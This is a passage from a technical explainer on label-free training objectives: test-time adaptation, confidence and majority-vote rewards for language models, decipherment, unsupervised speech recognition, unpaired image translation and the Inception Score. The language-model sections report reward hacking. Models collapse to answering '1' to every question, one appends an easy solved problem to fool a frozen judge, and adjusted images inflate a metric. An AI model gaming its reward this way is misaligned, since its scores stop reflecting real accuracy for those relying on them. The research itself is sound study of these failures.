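The order of the data can also violate the assumption. If images arrive sorted by class, a batch may contain only cats, and S will still push their predictions apart. Niu and colleagues tested sorted data with Tent, which has no balance term. Accuracy dropped from 18.0% to 2.1% for a ResNet-50 that computes μ and σ from each batch. Subtracting the batch average removes what the images have in common, which in a batch of cats includes many of the features that identify a cat. Accuracy rose from 29.9% to 47.3% for a vision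 transformer, whose normalisation does not depend on the batch.

### Images with several labels

The assumption fits even less well when an image can have several labels, such as a street scene with a car and a person. The model then gives each label its own probability, and researchers compute the balance term separately for each label. Büyükbaş and colleagues point out that the entropy is highest when a label's average probability is 0.5. If the predictions are confident, this means that the model predicts each label for half of the images.

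If a label belongs to 5% of the images, a correct and certain labelling gets 0.29 bits from the balance term, while assigning the label to an arbitrary half of the images gets 1 bit. In Clipart1k, a collection of drawings with 20 possible labels, the average image has 1.77 labels, but the balance term is highest when the average is ten.

Büyükbaş and colleagues extended SHOT to such data and tested it on five tasks. The scores are mean average precision, which measures how well the model ranks images with a given label above those without it. The second column gives the average share of images to which a label applies.

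| New data | Share with a given label | No adaptation | Extended SHOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AID (aerial images) | 30% | 52.32 | 53.59 |
| UCM (aerial images) | 19% | 54.22 | 44.65 |
| Clipart1k (drawings) | 9% | 39.77 | 45.11 |
| VOC (photographs) | 8% | 55.52 | 61.64 |
| Foggy Cityscapes (street scenes) | 46% | 55.88 | 52.71 |
| Average of the five | | 51.54 | 51.54 |

Adaptation did not improve results on average. The wrong target is probably not the main cause, because SHOT improved most where the true shares were farthest from half and got worse on the street scenes, where they were closest. The measure may miss some of the damage, since raising a label's probability equally in every image doesn't change the ranking. Büyükbaş and colleagues attribute part of the trouble to SHOT's linking term, which gives each image only the label with the nearest average.

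In their own method, removing the confidence and balance terms lowered the score by 1.35 points on the drawings and 0.23 on the photographs, so the two terms together helped slightly despite the wrong target. The method also used losses that tie the labels to the images' features and to the predictions of a slowly updated copy of the model. Because the test removed both terms at once, the benefit may have come entirely from the confidence term.

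## Training language models on their own confidence and agreement

Researchers also train language models on unlabelled data, much as Tent adapts image classifiers. In ordinary reinforcement learning on maths problems, the model writes several answers to each question, answers that match an answer key earn a reward, and training makes them more likely. Label-free methods replace the answer key with a reward computed from the model's own outputs. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, introduce one such method, RENT, and describe Tent as the most relevant earlier work.

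### Three rewards

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Let p₁ to p_T be these lists of probabilities for an answer of T tokens. RENT rewards low average entropy:

R = −(H(p₁) + … + H(p_T)) / T

Intuitor, the method of Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, rewards distance from complete uncertainty:

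R = (D(U, p₁) + … + D(U, p_T)) / T

Here U gives every token the same probability, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Both rewards rise as the model puts more of its probability on a few tokens.

TTRL, short for test-time reinforcement learning, uses agreement instead. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, sample N answers to the same question, extract the final results a₁ to a_N, and take the most common one as the label:

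R(a_j) = 1 if a_j is the most common result, and 0 otherwise

The question influences what the model writes, but none of the three formulas uses it after that. The code that Zuo and colleagues give for their reward takes only a list of outputs. The outputs must be grouped by question, but the reward doesn't depend on which question each group answers. Swapping the full sets of answers between two questions would leave every reward the same.

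All three rewards work like the confidence term. None of them includes a balance term, so even constant solutions can earn full marks.

### A hundred questions

Suppose a model answers 100 questions eight times each. The correct answers are whole numbers from 1 to 100. Ten questions have the answer 2, and the other 90 all have different answers. The table gives the average TTRL reward and how many of the 4,950 pairs of questions have the same most common answer.

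| How the model answers | Average reward | Pairs with the same answer | Questions right by majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly six times out of eight | 0.75 | 45 | 100 |
| Correctly every time | 1 | 45 | 100 |
| "1" every time | 1 | 4,950 | at most 1 |
| Question number i gets the answer i | 1 | 0 | about 1 |

A model that always answers "1" scores higher than one that is right three quarters of the time. Deducting points when different questions get the same answer penalizes the third model, but the fourth still gets full marks. It even outscores the perfect model, which loses points for the ten questions that share a correct answer.

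Any other way of assigning the answers 1 to 100, one to each question, would score as well as the fourth model, and there are 100! ways in total, or about 9 × 10^157. Questions aren't usually numbered, but a model could get a similar effect by answering with the largest number mentioned in the question. It would always give the same answer to the same question, and its answers would vary from question to question.

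### Early gains

These rewards often improve accuracy at first. The table gives some of the main results as percentages. Qwen models are open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. AIME 2024 has 30 hard competition problems, MATH500 has 500 easier ones, GSM8K has school word problems, and GPQA has advanced science questions.

| Reward | Model | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
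| TTRL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 12.9 | 40.2 |
| TTRL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 46.7 | 83.4 |
| TTRL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA | 29.1 | 27.7 |
| RENT | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 11.0 | 27.0 |
| RENT | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH500 | 76.2 | 82.3 |
| Intuitor | Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | 67.3 | 79.2 |
| Intuitor | Qwen2.5-3B | MATH500 | 54.4 | 61.2 |

The TTRL and RENT models in the table trained on the test questions, without the answers. The Intuitor model trained on 7,500 other maths problems. When trained with the answer key instead, the same model reached 82.6% on GSM8K and 63.6% on MATH500, only slightly more than with Intuitor. On a programming test, Intuitor raised the model's accuracy from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training with the answer key lowered it to 8.5%.

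Some of these gains have little to do with reasoning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on its own confidence and sorted its answers to MATH500 by whether they were right and whether they were in the required format. After 20 training steps, the number of right answers in the right format had risen from 260 to 288. But the number of right answers in any format had slipped from 291 to 289. The model had mostly learned to present answers that it could already find. By step 40, the total had dropped to 261. (The paper's text says 235, but its own counts add up to 261, so it seems to have swapped the totals for right and wrong answers.)

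In an extreme case, training the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B with Intuitor raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 0.2% to 71.1%. Before this training, the model responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, and the training taught it to respond coherently.

To check whether formatting explained RENT's gains, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained models with a reward for correct formatting alone. This raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's MATH500 score from 76.2% to 77.4%, while RENT raised it to 82.3%. On AIME, the formatting reward reached 15.6% and RENT reached 27.0%. Formatting therefore can't explain all of RENT's gains. However, RENT beat the formatting reward for only three of the six models on GSM8K, their only benchmark with separate training and test questions. Several of the six already scored above 85%, which left little room for improvement.

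The TTRL results also suggest that the starting models were more capable than their scores. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH500 problems and 36.3% of the medium ones, which is odd if the scores reflect mathematical ability. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After the model was trained on those problems, its answers averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were correct. On the hardest problems, where ability presumably matters more, accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%.

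### The case for sharpening

Defenders of these methods can accept that the reward contains no information about the correct answers, because the model already has some. He et al. prove that rewards of this kind *sharpen* the model's initial distribution, making already likely answers more likely. This helps when the model's confidence correlates with correctness.

Suppose that the model's most common answer is correct for 60 of the 100 questions, and that it gives this answer 40% of the time. For the other 40 questions, its most common answer is wrong, and it gives the correct answer 20% of the time. Its accuracy on a single attempt is 32%. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 60% without any information about which answers are correct, but the model never answers the other 40 questions correctly. As with trained image classifiers, the improvement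 comes from the starting weights.

Some results are better than this calculation predicts. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a set of competition problems, its average single-attempt accuracy rose to more than 20 points above its initial majority-vote accuracy. Sharpening the answers to each question separately could not achieve that. Because all questions share the same weights, learning from one can change the majority answer to another. Shorter, better-presented answers may also have helped.

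Zuo and colleagues offer a further explanation. At the start of training on AIME, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them differed from the majority answer and correctly received no reward.

Even when most of the rewards are correct, training can reinforce a wrong answer. Suppose that all eight answers to a question are wrong, two of them are "7", and the other six are all different. Six of the eight rewards are correct, but training makes only "7" more likely. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting cycle, in which a popular wrong answer earns rewards and its share of the votes grows. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that on complex problems the majority may reflect a systematic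 bias.

### Decline and collapse

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a majority-vote reward on DAPO, a collection of 17,398 maths problems, and tested it on other problems. Accuracy roughly doubled, peaking after 400 to 600 steps at 75% of the accuracy that training with the answer key eventually achieved. Accuracy then fell sharply while the reward jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every question with incoherent text and a final answer of "1".

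Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving the same response to every input is optimal for this reward. Any other fixed rule for choosing answers is also optimal, including one that always gives the correct answer, so the reward alone does not explain why training found the constant solution. They suggest that on hard problems, consistency is easier to learn than mathematics.

Confidence rewards also tend to fail eventually. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, most models improved for about 20 steps, then declined until they were less accurate than when they started. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of mind, became rarer. The researchers think that the models initially hesitated too much to finish their answers and later became too confident to reconsider them. Qwen2.5-Math kept improving, perhaps because it started with more mathematical knowledge.

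He et al. found the same rise and fall with every reward of this kind that they tested. The timing depended more on the starting model than on engineering choices. They proposed using the number of steps before collapse to predict how much a model would gain from training with an answer key.

The studies disagree about which reward is safest. Zhao and colleagues report that Intuitor trained stably while minimising entropy led to collapse. But when Prabhudesai and colleagues tested four rewards on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, RENT, which minimises entropy, had the best average over five benchmarks, at 57.7%. TTRL averaged 55.9%, Intuitor 55.5% and random rewards 52.8%. Prabhudesai and colleagues also improved several instruction-tuned models, whereas such models barely benefited in Zhang and colleagues' tests, possibly because Prabhudesai and colleagues mostly trained on the test questions.

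### Why more questions can be worse

With these rewards, more training data can make a model less reliable, the opposite of what happens in most machine learning. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) cites a finding by He and colleagues that training was stable with up to 128 problems, while sets of 512 or more consistently led models to exploit the reward.

Ding's explanation starts with a single question that has two possible answers, A and B. If the model gives A with probability p and training uses the majority of three samples, the average push towards A is proportional to

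F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is positive when p is above one half and negative below it, so the model moves towards whichever answer it already prefers. Now suppose that some weights affect a single question, while others push all questions towards the same answer. With N questions, the push on each one is proportional to

F/N + λ² × (average of F over all questions)

where λ measures how strongly the shared weights affect each question. If half the questions lean towards A and half towards B, the average starts near zero. But random sampling creates a slight imbalance, and as long as the model gives its preferred answers less than about 79% of the time, the imbalance grows. With more questions, each one takes longer to settle on its own answer, so the imbalance has more time to grow. Collapse occurs above roughly

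N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln(0.096/F₀))

where δ is the size of the initial imbalance and F₀ is the initial push towards each question's preferred answer. If λ is 0.2, δ is 0.01 and the model starts out giving its preferred answers 62% of the time, the limit is about 220 questions. At 56%, it is only about 100.

Ding's simulations followed the formula closely. In a small network resembling a language model, removing the shared weights prevented collapse, and restoring them brought it back. But the theory predicted individual runs of this network no better than a rule that always predicts collapse.

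Ding then added a balance term, a bonus for using different answers across questions. This stopped the network from giving every question the same answer, but the network collapsed to another shared pattern unrelated to the task, and accuracy still suffered. This result is the closest experimental counterpart to the model that gives question i the answer i, although here the questions shared a pattern instead of each getting an arbitrary answer.

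The theory also suggests why training on a few test questions can be safe. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 AIME problems and saw no collapse. For nearly every question, the model quickly settled on one answer. Once all samples for a question agree, they earn the same reward, so training no longer favors one over another.

### Keeping the old answers

Many methods penalize the model for moving far from its starting point, which prevents it from losing everything it had learned. They subtract β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained model's and the starting model's answers to the same question. This penalty is a linking term because swapping answers between questions changes its value.

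The usual penalties for diverging from the starting model are too weak to rule out collapse. Suppose the starting model answers "1" to a question 1% of the time. If we count only the final answer, a model that always answers "1" has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6, from the starting model. Shafayat and colleagues set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.001, so the penalty is less than 0.005, while raising agreement from half of the samples to all of them earns an extra 0.5. A much larger β would keep the model close to its starting point but would also prevent useful changes. Zhao and colleagues found that moderate values gave the best accuracy.

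Shafayat and colleagues had more success with fixed labels, rewarding the model for matching the starting model's majority answer to each question. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as the original method. Each question has its own target, so always answering "1" no longer earns the full reward. But the model is also rewarded for reproducing the starting model's mistakes.

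Freezing the judge instead of the labels had the opposite effect. Zhao and colleagues used the starting model as a frozen judge, scoring the trained model's answers by how confidently the judge predicted them. After about 100 steps, the trained model had learned to append an easy, already solved problem to each answer, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. The score depended on the question, but text that is easy to predict after any question could still raise it.

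Two other remedies from Shafayat and colleagues leave the reward unchanged. One is to stop training at the peak, which they could identify by labelling a sample of 1% of the problems. The other is to train only on the easiest third of the problems. The model showed no collapse in three passes over this third, even when the researchers selected it without labels, using the size of the majority. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) similarly accepts a majority answer as a label only if the consensus is strong. Strong agreement may well indicate a correct answer early in training, but a collapsed model gives the same answer every time, whether or not it is correct. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the field still has no formal framework for when such labels are reliable.

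### Asking the same question twice

*Co-rewarding* (2025) attributes collapse to rewards that use a single view of each question. One of its remedies is to add a reworded version of the question, which should get the same label as the original, as an altered copy of an image would. In He and colleagues' formula, an answer earns one point for matching the majority answer to the original question and another for matching the majority answer to the reworded one.

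Rewording the question lowers the score of a model that chooses answers by the exact wording, but not of one that always answers "1" or, if the rewording keeps the numbers, one that answers with the largest number in the question. *Co-rewarding* reports that rewording, together with a version whose rewards don't come directly from the current model, makes training much more stable. Rewording does not remove the constant solution, so any stability it adds must come from making that solution harder to reach.

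Contrast-consistent search, the probing method from Burns and colleagues, trains a probe to give opposite verdicts on the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question. This rules out a probe that labels everything "true". However, Farquhar and colleagues prove that a probe can still meet the requirement by splitting the questions into any two groups and calling the "Yes" version true in one group and false in the other, because the requirement links the two versions of each question but not the answers to different questions.

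### Checking the answer against the question

A tool outside the model can test an answer against the question. If the problem is to solve an equation, a program can substitute the answer and check whether the two sides match, so the answer "1" earns a reward only where 1 is a solution. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses tools in this way to correct popular wrong answers before they earn rewards.

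He and colleagues also tested self-verification, which relies on answers being easier to check than to find. Accuracy kept improving without the collapse they had seen with the other rewards, although they call the evidence preliminary. Such checks work best in fields like mathematics and programming, where a wrong answer often fails a mechanical test, and are harder to build for an essay or a medical opinion.

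## When the outputs are sentences rather than single labels

Most of the outputs so far have been class labels or short final answers, and shuffling these among the inputs leaves their distribution unchanged. Sentences have much more structure. Sutskever, Jozefowicz and colleagues point out in *Towards Principled Unsupervised Learning* (2015) that a speech recogniser can be judged by how plausible its transcripts are as language, without knowing whether they are correct. A system that turns thousands of recordings into fluent, varied sentences can hardly have done so by accident. If the outputs have enough structure, perhaps only the correct assignment of outputs to inputs can produce the right distribution.

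### Breaking a cipher by reading the output

A substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, always in the same way. The key is a table with 26 entries, and there are 26! possible tables, or about 2^88.4. Someone who intercepts a message can try tables and check only whether the result looks like English. This is an output-only score because it doesn't compare the result with the ciphertext or a correct answer.

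The check works because English is *redundant*. If all 26 letters were equally common and independent of each other, each would carry log₂ 26 = 4.7 bits of information. In meaningful text, a letter carries only about 1.5 bits, because its neighbours make it partly predictable. The difference, about 3.2 bits per letter, is the redundancy. A random string of L letters therefore has roughly one chance in 2^(3.2L) of reading as English, and the number of wrong tables that produce English by luck is about

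2^88.4 / 2^(3.2L)

For 20 letters, this is about 22 million tables, although many of them differ only in letters that the message doesn't contain. For 28 letters, it is less than 1. Claude Shannon introduced this threshold, the *unicity distance*, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He reported that 30-letter messages nearly always have a single solution, while 20-letter ones usually have several. A few words of ciphertext can therefore determine the correct reading, even though the score depends only on the output.

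### Why the letter table matters

Re-pairing still leaves the score unchanged, since shuffling correctly decoded texts among the messages doesn't make them any less English. But the shuffled solution lies outside the model class, because a letter table has to treat a letter the same way wherever it occurs, so no single table could produce the shuffled texts.

The more freedom the decoder has, the more letters are needed. The numbers in the table come from dividing that freedom, in bits, by the 3.2 bits that each letter of English removes.

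| What the decoder can choose | Freedom in bits | Letters needed |
|---|---|---|
| One shift of the whole alphabet | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| One letter table for all messages | 88.4 | 28 |
| Any letter at any position | 4.7 for every letter | No number is enough |

The formula is rough for very short messages. Pommerening notes in *Theoretical Security* that it gives 1.5 letters for the shift cipher, while an actual example suggested about 5.

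The decoder in the last row can turn any message into any other, so a message of 100 letters gives it 470 bits of freedom. Requiring the output to be English removes 320 of them, which leaves 150 bits, or about 10^45 possible English texts. More messages don't narrow the choice, because each one adds as much freedom as the last.

Restricting the decoder would not be enough if the language had no redundancy. If all letters were equally common and came in random order, every table would produce equally plausible text, however long the message. The balance-plus-confidence score S has this problem because equal shares are the only pattern it rewards in the labels.

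When outputs are rich, a poor score can also show that a restriction is wrong. A model that can sort photographs only by brightness reaches the maximum of S whether or not brightness separates cats from dogs. But if the sender had used a different kind of cipher, probably no letter table would turn a long message into English, so even the best table would score poorly. Shannon considered a proposed solution trustworthy if the message was much longer than the unicity distance, and highly suspicious if the message was about that length or shorter.

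### Output distribution matching

Sutskever and colleagues turned this idea into a general training objective, *output distribution matching*. It needs a collection of inputs and a separate collection of outputs, such as recordings and unrelated books, but no record of which belong together. Training looks for a function F that minimises

D(distribution of y, distribution of F(x))

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, x is an input and y is an output from the separate collection. They trace the idea to Casey (1986), who treated the reading of printed characters as solving a cryptogram.

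A function that is right about every input minimizes this objective, so Sutskever and colleagues argue that lowering it is almost guaranteed to help when the space of possible outputs is very large. They acknowledge that other functions may reach the same minimum. If F is flexible enough to turn any input distribution into any output distribution, matching cannot identify the right function. A small output space also provides too little information to identify it.

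They expected matching to succeed, in principle, when the data have long-range structure and F is *local*, meaning that changing one part of the input changes only the nearby output. A letter table is local. The decoder that can print any English text has the same output space but need not be local, so a large output space is not enough by itself.

On a cipher, the network matched the symbols perfectly when the two collections of text had the same statistics, but it failed to match words with similar meanings in English and Spanish books.

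Another test replaced each letter of *The Origin of Species* with a digit, shown as a handwritten image. A classifier labelled one image at a time, while a second network tried to distinguish runs of 20 predicted digits from runs of 20 real ones. The classifier was trained to make the two indistinguishable. Without labels, this did not produce an accurate classifier. The error was 4.7% with four labelled images but 72% with two. Training was very sensitive to the learning rates, so the failure may have come from the difficulty of finding the solution rather than ambiguity in the objective.

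### Reading scanned text from letter statistics

Liu, Chen and Deng (2017), in *Unsupervised Sequence Classification using Sequential Output Statistics*, succeeded without any labels. They trained a classifier on 153,221 images of printed characters, with 29 possible labels for the lower-case letters, the space and two punctuation marks. When the method uses pairs of neighbouring characters, its cost is

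J = −(sum over pairs i, j of p(i, j) × ln q(i, j))

where p(i, j) is how often character j follows character i in ordinary text, and q(i, j) is how often it does so in the classifier's output. The table gives error rates in per cent for statistics from different collections of text. The mixed collection includes text from the same source as the images.

| Statistics used | New York Times | Xinhua | Mixed |
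|---|---|---|---|
| Single characters | 71.83 | 72.14 | 71.25 |
| Pairs | 10.93 | 12.55 | 10.33 |
| Triples | 10.17 | 12.89 | 9.21 |

The same kind of classifier had an error of 4.63% when trained on the correct labels. Nearly all the improvement came from going from single characters to pairs. With single characters, the classifier only needs to use each label in the right proportion, and a vast number of wrong labellings do that. Pairs also depend on the order of the images on the page, so swapping the labels of two characters changes which labels are adjacent, and this usually changes the score. But swapping the labels of two whole lines leaves the score unchanged, so the re-pairing argument still applies to lines.

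The classifier must also be unable to memorise the images. A network that could recognise each of the 153,221 images could output any English text of the same length, even if it classified one image at a time. Liu and colleagues used a linear classifier on 200 features per image, which has only 5,800 weights and cannot easily give unrelated labels to similar images.

Testing on new pages would reveal a network that had memorised individual characters, because its labels would no longer form plausible sequences. A function that hashed each line and printed a stored English sentence of the right length would still pass the test.

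An earlier method, from *Unsupervised Learning of Predictors from Unpaired Input-Output Samples* (2016), had a problem with constant solutions. It rewarded output that was probable under a language model, and Liu and colleagues explain that a classifier can do well on such an objective by repeating the most probable output. In their test, the method had an error of 83.37%, the same as printing a space every time. J heavily penalizes leaving out any pair that is common in real text, so it acts as a much more detailed balance term.

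Although J was a good objective, training on it with ordinary gradient descent on small batches worked poorly. Liu and colleagues got an error of 83.09% with batches of 10 and still 56.48% with batches of 10,000. To reach 9.59% with pairs, they had to reformulate the problem to avoid the bias that small batches introduce.

### Speech recognition without transcripts

Speech is harder to match to text than printed characters are. The 2022 review *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* explains that the stretch of sound corresponding to each unit of text varies in length, so researchers try to make the units of speech and text more alike before matching them.

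Baevski, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Speech Recognition*, did this for both the text and the audio. They converted the text into *phonemes*, the distinct sounds of a language (the word "cat" has three). They took audio features from wav2vec 2.0, a network trained on recordings without transcripts, grouped them into 128 clusters, and cut the audio wherever the cluster changed. Their system, wav2vec-U, then used a small network to turn each segment into a phoneme, while a second network was trained to distinguish the resulting sequences from those of real text.

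The small network had about 90,000 parameters and processed four neighbouring segments at a time, and the wav2vec 2.0 features stayed fixed. Training also included a balance term that rewarded the use of many different phonemes. The next table gives percentage error rates, measured on phonemes for TIMIT, a small collection of English recordings, and on words for the others. Self-training means training further models on the first model's transcripts.

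| Test | Adversarial training | After self-training |
|---|---|---|
| TIMIT, matched text | 16.6 | 11.3 |
| TIMIT, unmatched text | 24.4 | 18.6 |
| English audiobooks, noisier test set | 18.0 | 6.5 |
| Six other European languages, average | 43.9 | 18.6 |
| Swahili | 52.6 | 32.2 |

A stronger language model reduced the system's error on the audiobooks to 5.9%, without any training on recordings paired with their transcripts. The best system in the comparison that had transcripts had an error of 2.6%. On TIMIT, the best earlier method without transcripts had errors of 26.1% with matched text and 33.1% with unmatched text.

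Matched text is the correct transcripts, no longer paired with their recordings, so it gives the true output distribution almost exactly. Unmatched text is more realistic, and errors were higher with it. The unmatched test also used less training text and a different division of the data, so the mismatch may not explain the whole difference. But *Unsupervised Speech Recognition via Segmental Empirical Output Distribution Matching* (2018) also found a larger gap to supervised training when its language model did not match the recordings.

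The quality of the fixed features mattered a great deal. Baevski and colleagues took them from the 15th of wav2vec 2.0's 24 blocks, after finding that most of the first ten blocks and the final ones were poor at distinguishing phonemes. They compared the blocks using labelled speech, so transcripts had some influence on the design, although the 15th block also worked well in all eight languages they checked.

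To choose settings without transcripts, they combined a measure of fluency with the share of phonemes in use, since a model can produce "fluent but trivial transcriptions". On TIMIT, error rates were only 0.3 to 1.2 points higher than when settings were chosen with labelled data. *Towards End-to-end Unsupervised Speech Recognition* (2022) tied the network more directly to the audio by adding a term that trains it to predict labels derived from the sound wave.

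### When recovery is possible

*Sequence-Level Unsupervised Training in Speech Recognition* (Yang, Barkoczi and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions under which matching the distributions recovers the correct labels. First, speakers must turn each label into sound by the same rule at every position, regardless of the neighbouring labels. Second, no label's pattern of frequencies across positions can be a combination of the other labels' patterns.

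As an example, take a language with two phonemes, A and B, and utterances of two sounds. Text shows that A fills the first position 80% of the time and the second 30%. In the recordings, a certain sound occurs in the first position 74% of the time and in the second 34%. If a and b are the probabilities that speakers produce this sound for A and for B, then

0.8a + 0.2b = 0.74

0.3a + 0.7b = 0.34

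The only solution is a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, so the sound usually stands for A. If A were equally common in both positions, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions. If speakers followed a different rule in each position, there would be four unknowns but only two equations. With single labels instead of sequences, there is only one equation. Yang and colleagues show that a model can then match the distribution perfectly and still make errors.

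Under both conditions, they prove that

excess error ≤ N² × M × (difference between the true and modelled distributions of speech)

Here N is the length of the sequence, and M grows as the labels become harder to distinguish by position. The excess error is measured against the best possible classifier. For a sequence of 100 sounds, N² is 10,000, so only a nearly perfect match guarantees a low error. On the transcripts of a large English collection, their measure of whether the labels are distinguishable was about 0.0003, where 0 would mean they are not. They consider this value sufficient, but it makes M large. Their simulations used sequences of only three sounds.

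Yang and colleagues also show that recovery can fail if either condition does not hold and nothing else constrains the solution. For the condition on positions, their counterexample is a language in which neighbouring labels are independent. Real languages have patterns in the order of their sounds, and such patterns made the printed characters readable, so recovery may be possible in practice even where this condition fails.

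### Translating images without pairs

In unpaired image translation, the network has this freedom again. The task is to turn pictures from one collection into corresponding pictures from another, such as photographs of faces into cartoons, without examples of which face goes with which cartoon. The network typically transforms the whole image at once, and it has no small alphabet of recurring parts that it must treat consistently.

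*Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (2026) describes the difficulty in terms of *measure-preserving automorphisms*, which are functions that rearrange at least some members of a distribution but leave the distribution itself unchanged. If g is the correct translation and h is such a function for the target pictures, then h(g(x)) has the same output distribution as g(x). For a finite collection in which all pictures are equally common, h only changes which target picture is paired with each input. When the task was to translate handwritten digits into rotated digits, methods that only matched distributions turned a "7" into a different rotated digit.

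Shannon had found the same condition for ciphers. He proved that no amount of ciphertext reveals anything about the key if and only if swapping any key for any other leaves the distribution of messages unchanged.

A popular addition is *cycle consistency*, which trains a second network to translate the pictures back and penalises any difference from the original. If the first network applies g and then scrambles the results with h, the second can undo h and then reverse g. This recovers every picture, so the penalty is zero. With ten equally common digits, a translator could permute the digit classes in 10! ways, and a second network could reverse any of them.

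Cycle consistency excludes constant solutions, because the second network cannot recover different originals from identical outputs. Researchers use it to make the translation invertible (*Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability*, 2025). If the second network is fixed, scrambling the outputs raises the penalty, so cycle consistency is a linking term in that narrow sense. But the two networks train together, and the second can learn to undo any invertible scrambling the first introduces.

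### Simple maps and similar pictures

Unpaired translation often works despite this. Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017), in *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings*, attribute its success to simplicity. There seem to be infinitely many alternative translations, but they argue that it is reasonable to expect the least complex one to be unique. They measure complexity by network depth and recommend networks not much larger than the smallest that can match the distributions. This resembles the restriction to a letter table, except that nobody has to specify the table's form in advance.

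However, two translations can be equally simple. Suppose the inputs and outputs are numbers that follow the same bell curve centred at 0, and the correct translation leaves every number unchanged. Reversing every number's sign gives the same bell curve and is hardly more complex.

Something similar seems to have happened when Sutskever and colleagues trained a network to match images of digits with copies whose pixels they had rearranged, all in the same way. One version found the right correspondence but inverted the brightness of the images, and they could not explain why. The network's formula suggests a reason. This version used tanh, for which tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). Reversing the signs of the first and last layers for one collection leaves the network's reconstruction of that collection unchanged but inverts every image translated into it, and the two solutions have the same training loss.

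Other methods choose among translations by comparing the input with the output. *Extremal Domain Translation with Neural Optimal Transport* (2023) looks for the translation that keeps each picture as similar as possible to the original while still producing pictures from the target collection. De Bézenac, Ayed and Gallinari (2019), in *Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation*, prove that exactly one best translation exists for a large family of ways of measuring the difference between input and output. *One-Sided Unsupervised Domain Mapping* (2017) compares pairs of pictures instead, assuming that two inputs far apart should have translations far apart.

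These are linking terms because re-pairing the pictures changes the distances. But as in clustering, a badly chosen distance can favour the wrong solution. If the task is to rotate digits by 90 degrees, the correct translation may share few pixels with the original, and a different rotated digit may be closer to it.

### Matching subgroups and using known pairs

A little extra information can remove much of the ambiguity. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* builds on a result by Shrestha and Fu (2024), who divide both collections into corresponding subgroups and require a single translation to match each subgroup to its counterpart. For faces and cartoons, the subgroups might be dark-haired and fair-haired characters. Two subgroups can be enough to determine the translation, even when no individual examples are paired.

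In the example with numbers, suppose one subgroup follows a bell curve centred at 0 and the other follows one centred at 1. Reversing every sign still matches the first subgroup but moves the centre of the second to −1, so this wrong translation no longer fits. The subgroups have to differ in a way that rules out the wrong translation, though. If both bell curves were centred at 0 and differed only in width, reversing the signs would still match both. The 2025 work applies the same principle to methods that move inputs gradually towards their translations, and tests it on synthetic data, route planning for crowds of robots and image translation.

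*Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* goes further, claiming in its title that a single alignment can be enough. In the example with numbers, knowing that 1 translates to 1 rules out reversing the signs. But if a translator can rearrange individual pictures freely, one known pair determines the translation of only that picture, just as one labelled photograph doesn't determine the other labels in a hash labelling. So a single alignment can be enough only if something else already restricts the translation to a few possibilities.

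## Judging a finished model from its predictions alone

Researchers also use output-only scores to grade models after training. A high score may be better evidence for a model that was never trained on it than for one that was, because training can exploit the score. How much better depends on the methods used to produce and select the models.

### The Inception Score

An image generator has no answer key, because no single picture is the correct output. Salimans and colleagues therefore proposed the Inception Score in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016). (GANs, or generative adversarial networks, are a family of image generators.) The method runs the generated images through Inception, a classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and collects its outputs. As Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, show, the logarithm of the result is the balance-plus-confidence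 score. With S in bits,

Inception Score = 2^S

so the score runs from 1 to 1,000. The confidence term is meant to reward pictures of clear objects, and the balance term to reward variety. In early tests on CIFAR10-style images, the score agreed well with people's ratings of realism.

A generator can reach 1,000 with a single photograph per class. If it has memorised those photographs and outputs them equally often, and the classifier is certain about all of them, then S is log₂ 1,000, the maximum for any generator.

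The pictures can score well without showing anything, because the score depends only on the outputs a fixed classifier gives them. In clustering, by contrast, the images are fixed and the score ignores which image gets which label. Barratt and Sharma demonstrated this weakness by starting from random noise, picking a class, and changing every pixel slightly in whichever direction raised the classifier's probability for that class. They repeated this step 100 times before moving on to the next class. They did the same to pictures from an existing generator, and the pictures looked no more natural afterwards.

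| Images | Inception Score |
|---|---|
| Real photographs, CIFAR10 | 9.7 to 11.2 |
| Real photographs, ImageNet | 63.0 to 65.9 |
| Generator's pictures, adjusted | about 900 |
| Random noise, adjusted | 986 |

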